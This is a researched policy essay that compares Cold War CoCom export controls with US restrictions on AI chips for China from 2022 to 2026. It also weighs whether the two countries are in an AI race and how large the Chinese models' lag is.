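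The allies disagreed more about the costs of restricting trade than about the Soviet threat. During the Korean War they began restricting trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, but Britain, concerned about Hong Kong, dropped the difference in 1957. In 1982 Reagan tried to stop European firms from using American designs in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher distrusted the Soviet Union as much as he did, but her government ordered British firms to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave way that November. IATP's critical paper *Export Controls* describes a lasting difference of this kind, with the allies defining security differently from Washington and caring more about trade.

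By 1990 CoCom's members were arguing over how far to shorten the dual-use list. The Heritage Foundation wanted to keep the test of "strategic significance", which covered any technology that made an adversary's forces more effective. That test has no obvious limit, since even better telephones make an army more effective. CoCom closed in March 1994.

### Products and know-how

In 1976 a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments, argued that the United States should put less effort into controlling finished products and more into controlling design and manufacturing know-how, together with the few "keystone" machines on which a production line depends. It reasoned that a computer would be out of date in a few years, but a country that bought a factory, with engineers to teach its workers, could make computers for decades.

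The National Academies' panel reached much the same view from intelligence reports. It thought that reverse-engineering Western products such as dense computer chips was generally unproductive, but that a few of the right manufacturing machines could help the Soviet Union a great deal. Congress adopted the idea in 1979 and told the Pentagon to list the critical technologies. The list ran to hundreds of pages, perhaps because officials risked blame for leaving something out but not for making the list too long.

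In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, shipped computer-guided milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad between 1982 and 1984. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the electronic controllers. Both firms had told their governments that the equipment was simpler than it was. The shipyard could use the machines to cut smoother, quieter propellers for submarines, which the US Navy tracked by their noise. An employee of the trading company that had arranged the deal reported it to CoCom in December 1985, but the Japanese government accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. When the story came out in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned.

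That June, *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (Lichenstein, 1987) concluded from the affair that better Western weapons had to make up for an unfavourable military balance in Europe, so leaks through allies endangered the West. The affair is good evidence that the Soviet navy would use civilian machinery if it could get it, but weaker evidence of how much damage this did. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval officer, had also been selling secrets to Moscow since the late 1960s, including some that showed how easily the Americans could follow its submarines. Norwegian police also found that firms in several other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union similar machines. If they were right, the embargo on these tools had been failing unnoticed for years.

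### Why Soviet computers fell behind

The Soviet Union started well in computing. Its engineers had the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe running in 1951, and in 1953 the country became the third to produce a computer in series (Goodman 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*).

Soviet computing then fell a long way behind, and Goodman attributes much of this to Soviet choices. Planners and generals wanted computers for scientific calculation and saw little use for them in offices, where American firms were finding most of their customers. The Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 of its M-20 and M-220 machines over about fifteen years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them, and that it must have decided not to. The government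 also kept its own specialists from travelling, which no Western embargo required, and this cut them off from the personal contact through which know-how spreads best.

In the late 1960s Moscow changed course and decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The copies were called Ryad, and the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* dates the project's announcement to 1967. According to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), the plan was to have 35,000 Ryad machines working across the Soviet bloc by 1980.

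The Soviet Ryad computers were copied from American machines, so they could be no more up to date than the originals. In the 1970s Time reported that the top Ryad design, not yet in use, would perform 1.5 million operations a second, compared with up to 12 million for the American Cyber 76. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let the Cyber's maker sell one to the Soviet weather service, because a computer that can forecast storms can also simulate nuclear explosions.

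According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, slow computers had probably not held Soviet weapons designers back much, because they had tended to avoid the complex, multipurpose weapons that need computers. The agency expected that to change as Western weapons improved.

Soviet agencies made a large effort to evade the embargo. In 1981 French intelligence obtained the "Farewell" papers, Soviet documents on the collection of Western technology. Using these papers, the National Academies' panel reported that the programme met more than 3,500 requests from industrial ministries between 1976 and 1980, and that its budget was well over $1 billion in 1980 alone. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70 per cent of what they targeted and acquired was under some form of Western security control. The controls evidently covered technology Moscow wanted, but Soviet agents obtained much of it anyway.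 The panel counted the expense as a benefit of the controls, since without them Moscow would have bought the technology cheaply or developed it with the help of purchases.

Even so, the panel judged that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and was not catching up. It thought the gap might be widening, because the Soviet Union had come to depend on Western equipment that was out of date. This is a surprising argument for selling a rival older products, and people made it again forty years later in the dispute over Chinese chips.

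Refusing to trade with Moscow cost the United States little. In 1985 it exported about $360 billion of goods, less than 1 per cent of which went to the Soviet bloc and more than 60 per cent to CoCom countries. But the licensing system slowed sales to those friendly countries, and the panel put the total loss at about $9 billion a year and 188,000 jobs. It wanted to keep the controls but warned that the government risked overcorrecting.

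Export controls probably held back Soviet production of advanced chips, which depends heavily on a few machines. But most of the Soviet lag in computing seems to have had domestic causes, so the Soviet case is a poor guide to how well denial works against a country with thousands of eager computer customers and engineers who are free to travel.

### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. The American company Nvidia designs the best of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department used this supply chain to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. It required licences, which it meant to refuse, for selling China the chips or the equipment to make them, and barred Americans from helping Chinese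 factories produce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, later described these chips as "critical for military advantage". Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on equipment in 2023.

The rules had to define "advanced", and Nvidia designed chips that fell short of the definition. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with each other, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test on links and relied on *total processing performance*, roughly the trillions of operations a chip does each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, well above the new limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored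 about half the limit but had plenty of fast memory, which helps in running a trained model.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of that memory, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and of more kinds of factory equipment. It also added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024). The next month its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check more carefully whom they were working for. TSMC had unwittingly made parts for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company at the centre of Beijing's chip plans.

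The Biden administration's last step, also in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that most countries faced a cap equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years. The cap applied to both Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

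The Trump administration first tightened export controls on chips for China, then loosened them. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped sales of the H20, and in July it let them resume. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with better memory, and that the government would take a 25 per cent fee. A rule of January 2026 had the bureau review each case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers had to certify that American buyers had enough chips, and had to have the chips for export tested in the United States first, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes.

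On 16 November 2026 the bureau closed a gap that had been open since the beginning. Chinese companies could not import the best chips, but they could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for its chips if it gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million points of processing performance, the equivalent of only about 760 H100s (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre already owns, if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

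### Military use

The Soviet state owned every Soviet computer, so the army could ask for any computer sold to Moscow. Most Chinese AI chips belong to private companies that run shops, games and search engines. He and Heeks report that the Chinese army has said it is moving towards "intelligentized warfare". Beijing also has an official policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. Neither fact shows how many chips the army uses or needs.

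The American government has been inconsistent about this premise. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for Chinese firms in six months, out of 3.4 million requested. About 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). The Justice Department had called the H200 "integral to modern military applications", a phrase that Democrats quoted back to the administration (Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*).

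Supporters of the controls can reply that they don't need to trace particular chips. If computing power is as useful as electricity, a country with more of it will have a stronger army whoever owns the data centres. This argument is reasonable, but it means the controls restrict China's economic growth as well as its weapons, so Chinese officials have some reason to call them containment.

### Smuggling and substitutes

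American controls have clearly limited how much computing power China has, though some chips still get through. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as missing and allowed for undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by how much each seemed to sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which is somewhat reassuring, though both depend heavily on guesses about undetected smuggling. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment.

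Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI expected it to make about 1.5 million in 2026, nearly double the previous year's number. But its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output for the year would come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The 879,000 chips that Washington approved would therefore have matched a year of Huawei's production if Nvidia and AMD had delivered them.

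Part of that output also depends on foreign parts. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of HBM from South Korea, and Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. As of November 2026, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), although one was reportedly at the trial production stage. The controls on memory and factory equipment seem to be more effective than those on finished chips, much as Bucy would have predicted. But an AI chip is not quite a finished product in Bucy's sense, because its owner uses it to make models, which makes it a kind of production equipment too.

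The result is a large gap in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Estimates of China's total range from about 2 million H100-equivalents, implied by Epoch AI's smuggling figures, to the 2.7 or 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The higher figures include capacity that Chinese firms rented from Western clouds.

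It is harder to say how long the gap will last. Chinese manufacturers plan to raise production of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips, from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors that domestic chips were only two years behind and that the real problem was a shortage of them, which he expected to ease within about five years. Epoch AI expects the chips to still trail by three or four years in 2030. Liang had reason to sound optimistic to investors, but he also buys the chips, so he probably knows them well. Both he and Epoch AI expect China to be short of computing power until at least 2028.

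### What Chinese laboratories did with less

Having fewer chips has not kept Chinese models far behind. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, and argued that the American advantage lay in the total stock of chips, which determines how many people and companies can use AI at once. The best Chinese models still trailed late in 2026, so the forecast was somewhat early, but few people in 2022 would have expected such a small gap.

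DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is weaker evidence against the controls than many commentators thought, because its engineers had trained its models mainly on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The release of its V4 model in April 2026 matters more, because V4 was the first major Chinese model adapted to Huawei's chips before Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) credits V4 with much of the rise in demand for Huawei's Ascend chips. But running a model is easier than training one. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If Meituan is right, Chinese firms can now both train and run models without Nvidia, though more slowly and at greater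 cost.

Some observers think the chip shortage has helped Chinese engineers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects it to the rise of Chinese models that need little computing power. I suspect shortages do push engineers anywhere to use chips more efficiently, but this gives China less of an advantage than it seems to. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, and an American laboratory that copies a method for saving chips still has ten times as many chips to use it on.

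 Across the two countries as a whole, the ratio is nearer seven to one.

### Did denial provoke the effort?

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022, and it set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to Chinese supercomputer centres, and a year later the world's fastest supercomputer was a Chinese machine with Chinese processors. Engineers had been working on those processors for years, so the ban can't have prompted their development, though it did remove the option of buying Intel's.

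The 2022 controls probably did the same thing on a larger scale. Chinese officials had money and ambition before 2022, but Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips and software. When those companies could no longer count on Nvidia, they turned to Huawei. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero.

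That share did not recover when Washington relaxed the rules. In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology. According to the report that UDN relayed, senior Chinese officials found this insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned big users of AI that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor. In July 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that very few H200s had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped sending them. Whether or not the restrictions had started China's push for domestic chips, it continued after they were relaxed.

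Denying chips to China has also hurt the United States more than denying computers to the Soviet Union did. Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 ban, so its lost sales after the ban were probably large too. China can also retaliate. It restricted exports of rare earths, minerals used in magnets and much electronics, and Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025) lists this among the pressures on Trump when he released the H200.

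### Two policies from one image of China

The sharpest American dispute over the controls is between people who agree that China is a dangerous rival that must not win. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues for tighter controls and warns that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).

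David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI in 2025, thought the danger was a world that runs on Chinese technology. If Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, he said, "that means we lost". On this view, each chip Nvidia sells in China takes a sale from Huawei, which needs sales to improve. Nvidia agrees, and would earn billions if the government allowed the sales. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit if they had fewer chips. Both companies have a stake in the policy, as the armed services did in their missile estimates, but that does not show who is right.

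The two policies rest on different assumptions about substitutes, provocation and time. Suppose Chinese factories make 1 million H100-equivalents this year and, under denial, double their output every year. Suppose American firms could instead sell China 3 million a year. The table shows China's total supply since the start, in millions, depending on whether those sales slow the growth of Chinese output to 50 per cent a year or leave it unchanged.

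| After | No sales | Sales slow Chinese makers | Sales do not slow them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 years | 3 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 3 years | 7 | 13.8 | 16 |
| 4 years | 15 | 20.1 | 27 |
| 5 years | 31 | 28.2 | 46 |

If sales slow Chinese chipmakers, selling gives China more computing power for four years and less from the fifth. Sacks's policy then makes sense if the contest is long and commercial, and Amodei's if powerful AI will settle it within a few years. If sales do not slow Chinese chipmakers, selling helps China throughout. The shortage of HBM may well keep Chinese production growing more slowly than the assumed doubling, which would delay the point at which selling leaves China with less computing power.

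The evidence so far favours the last column. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the hope of keeping China dependent "a delusion", because Beijing will try to build its own industry whatever Washington does. The Institute for Progress says that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, and that Beijing can reserve customers for Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

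Chinese companies and their regulators wanted different things, so Baker oversimplifies when he describes China as a single planner bent on bankrupting Nvidia. American firms would not have applied to ship 3.4 million chips without Chinese companies eager to buy them. The regulators won, helped by Lutnick's remark. A quieter American policy might have made their case harder to argue.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed letting China buy chips only slightly better than the best it can mass-produce, and raising the limit as Chinese chips improve (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*). Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese laboratories much that they could not get at home. But the limit would have to cover the number of chips as well as their quality, since millions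 of mediocre chips add up to a lot of computing power. It would also depend on American estimates of what Huawei can make, which would come from officials and companies with a stake in them. Moolenaar complained that the H200 decision rested partly on an inflated view of Huawei, and that the company's apparent progress had come from parts it obtained illegally in Taiwan and South Korea (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). Unlike in the dispute over the missile gap, the people with a reason to make the rival look strong are those who want to sell to it.

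## Whether the United States and China are racing in AI

Amodei and Sacks both want the United States to win the AI race, but they mean different things by winning. Amodei means having powerful AI and the military strength it could bring, while Sacks means a world that runs on American chips and software. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* draws the same distinction and likens the economic contest more to securing oil than to building nuclear weapons. Politicians use the word "race" even more loosely. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Representative Brett Guthrie appealed to competition with China in a hearing on broadband permits and compared how fast the two countries build railways.

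The AI race claim, that one country will get there first and win, needs three things to be true:

- **Shared goal:** both countries are trying to reach the same thing.
- **Reaction:** each goes faster because of the other.
- **Lasting advantage:** whoever gets there first stays ahead.

An ordinary arms race, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany, requires only that each side react to the other. By late 2026, whether the United States and China were racing in AI depended on which contest was considered.

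| Contest | Shared goal | Reaction | Lasting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Companies in both countries, but apparently not Beijing | Strong in Chinese chipmaking, weaker among American laboratories | Unknown |
| Military AI | Yes | Yes, in part | Probably temporary |
| Selling models | Yes | In part | Little sign so far |
| Spreading AI through the economy | Yes, but both can succeed | Little | No |

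### How the claim spread

Americans reacted quickly to the AI plan that China's State Council published in July 2017. Transformer reports that the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS paid for an article in The Atlantic that placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, and there is still no public sign of such a project.

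People were describing AI as a competition before the plan. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a contest between countries or companies. They reported in *Mainframes* that the number of such articles grew between 2012 and 2019, but that their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. The Americans most often associated with using this language to change policy came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

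For a second study, CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020. In 2020 the competition story appeared about as often as the stories about killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work combined. Yet more than 95 per cent of the articles contained none of the four.

Both studies cover journalism rather than laws or strategies, and they end before most of the decisions relevant here. A newer sample by Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, covers 300,000 words from politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Stone found four dominant frames, including one of a journey that is also a race. Industry speakers used this frame far more consistently than campaigners or academics used any frame. Such counts show who talks about a race, but they cannot establish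 that one is happening.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also accepted that such talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked with the commission, was one of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls. Several of those officials had also worked at CSET, so its researchers were measuring a debate that included their former colleagues.

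In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defined the prize more clearly in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI was close, that a lead of months might decide who dominated the world, and that the free world's survival was at stake. But he was forecasting a race with China, since he treated a Chinese national effort as still to come and discussed what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised. Soon after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer put the fund at more than $1.5 billion.

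In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Altman had described a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2017.

The Trump administration kept the word "race" in its Action Plan of July 2025 but was less clear about what winning meant. One of its AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, had dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction". Sacks defined winning by the spread of American technology. Two critics who wanted a harder line on China counted only two mentions of the country in the plan. OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments to the government on what the plan should contain.

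Officials spoke more strongly in 2026. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Two days later Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the United States a "superhero" and China a "supervillain". Democrats used milder language. *Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* (Office of Representative André Carson) warned of a future of censorship and surveillance if Chinese models won. In September Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

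### Does Beijing want AGI?

The best-known critic of the claim is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk and one of the two who warned about race talk in 2018. In a chapter called "The most dangerous fiction", he argued that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) largely agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, finding it "far from clear" that a race is under way. "When the chips are down", a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American technology companies used the claim to support policies they wanted. Transformer's account draws on this paper, so the two are not independent evidence.

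The critics rely mainly on evidence that the two countries do not share a goal. AI+, Beijing's most detailed AI programme, aims to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, much as Internet+ did with the internet in 2015. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology to strengthen many industries and were not aiming at AGI.

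The 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, is slight evidence the other way, because it includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording to suggest that Beijing is not committed to any specific approach. But a government can want AGI before it has settled on a method, so the phrase is weak evidence for either view. The Chinese term is also vaguer than the English one, and translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

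What Beijing does with China's chips is a better guide to its aims than the wording of its plans. China has roughly a seventh of America's computing power, spread among many companies. If Beijing meant to reach AGI first, it would have a strong reason to gather that power in one place, but it has made no concerted move to do so. Officials have already told private companies which chips to buy and could change course quickly, so this is better evidence of Beijing's aim now than of its aim in two years.

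A secret project could also explain all this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Beijing's internal discussions are closed, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive revisions of rules. But secrecy leaves traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese laboratories still publish detailed technical reports, and many let anyone download their models. Rendall and colleagues also observe that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

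China's lower spending is weaker evidence that it is not racing than the critics suggest. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or some $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But Chan attributes much of the difference to American export controls and scarcer capital, so Chinese companies may want AGI as much as American ones do even though they spend less.

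The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all declared AGI an aim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI had become the company's primary objective. Chinese scientists often mean something different by the term. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for AGI research, doubts that ever larger language models will produce AGI and thinks a truly general system must act in the physical world. An American and a Chinese laboratory could therefore both be pursuing "AGI" while building different things, though DeepSeek and Alibaba build language models much like the American ones.

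The case against a race sometimes depends on comparing unlike things. The headline of Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, compares a country with companies. If the ambitions of private laboratories are evidence that the United States is racing, then DeepSeek's and Alibaba's ambitions should be evidence that China is too. The two governments look more alike than the headline implies, since Beijing has not made AGI a priority and Trump administration officials disagree about whether it is near. Rendall and colleagues add that a U.S. government bent on racing would hardly have loosened its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip.

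### Who speeds up because of whom

American AI laboratories compete more closely with each other than with Chinese ones. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 (according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two. If Anthropic had paused that month, its American competitors would have passed it before any Chinese company did, and they would have had the same reason to hurry even if China had no AI companies. A paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and another between the superpowers.

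Chinese progress has given Americans arguments for developing AI faster, but it is harder to show that it has made them do so. On 20 January 2025 Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right, but the cancellation cannot have been a response to it. In July 2026 Sacks cited another new Chinese model, Kimi K3, as a reason not to slow American development with heavy regulation. China may have influenced his position, but an official who already opposed regulation would have said the same.

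The reaction is easier to see on the Chinese side, in chips. Chan's testimony fits the history of the export controls. He described China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like", almost the phrase the commission had used in 2024, but he did not apply it to Chinese AI models. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions lead a cornered China to look for leverage of its own, possibly over Taiwan. Much of the reaction therefore concerns supply chains rather than the speed of AGI research.

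The two countries' laboratories also affect each other through copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large distillation campaigns and attributed several to Chinese laboratories, some of which deny relying on the method. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee that the copying was part of an illicit, state-backed campaign. Chan thought the campaigns were serious, but that distillation was too limited to explain Chinese progress and that much of this progress came from real innovations. To the extent that Chinese laboratories do distil American models, each American advance also helps them, which partly defeats the purpose of racing to stay ahead.

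### What would make a lead last

A lead of a few months matters little unless something makes it permanent. The usual argument that this will happen, which Mast made in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, is that AI improves other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead".

An example shows what he meant. If one laboratory is seven months ahead of another, and the capability of both doubles every six months on some measure, the leader is always about 2.2 times as capable as the follower. But suppose AI speeds up AI research, so that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. The lead is still seven months, but the leader goes from being 2.3 times as capable as the follower after seven months to about 11 times as capable after two years.

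Amadori and colleagues call the full belief the dominance doctrine. In this doctrine, the leader's AI next designs weapons and defences that no rival can match, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or interceptors that stop its missiles. The leader could then disarm every other state with few losses and stay in charge. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces much of the American thinking behind the chip controls to this idea.

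The doctrine can fail for several reasons. In the arithmetic above, the follower learns nothing from the leader, but so far followers have learned from leaders. Contributors to Lawfare argue that AI knowledge leaks and that rivals soon copy it, and espionage could shorten a lead further. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that nuclear states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A shortage of chips, electricity or time to run experiments might also slow research, so that each doubling no longer takes less time than the last. Finally, the leader gains nothing if it loses control of the AI it has built.

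In a piece for the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang objects that the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself, and that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence unless its advantage were immediately decisive. He adds that Stalin blockaded Berlin even during the American nuclear monopoly. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues, by contrast, that AGI might give the winner so large a first-mover advantage that the loser would never catch up. Each side would then be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to avoid coming second.

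Nobody can settle this by pointing to past technologies, because the dominance doctrine depends on AI doing something that no past technology did. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thinks a leader could plausibly make its advantage permanent at some point, so he and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about what China is doing. If Chinese leaders came to share Aschenbrenner's belief in a lasting advantage, they would have a strong reason to adopt the goal that Beijing now seems to lack. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could persuade them.

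### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ran from almost nothing to a year and a half, the upper end of Trump's estimate. Stanford's annual AI survey said in the spring that the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). But CAISI, a US government testing centre, placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares that finding with Artificial Analysis's index, which showed a roughly constant gap.

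In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the best downloadable Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). In October Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent on the LiveBench test, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis, 28 per cent below the best American model's 65.

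Much of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. On LiveBench the scores were 83.4 and 81.1, but when the best models all score near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can represent months of work. The November gap may overstate the difference, because Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models did worse. Estimates in months are easier to compare, and most put the lead at four to eight. Epoch AI's latest estimate was six to seven months, and closing the overseas rental loophole and tightening defences against distillation may raise it to nine. All these measurements leave out unreleased models.

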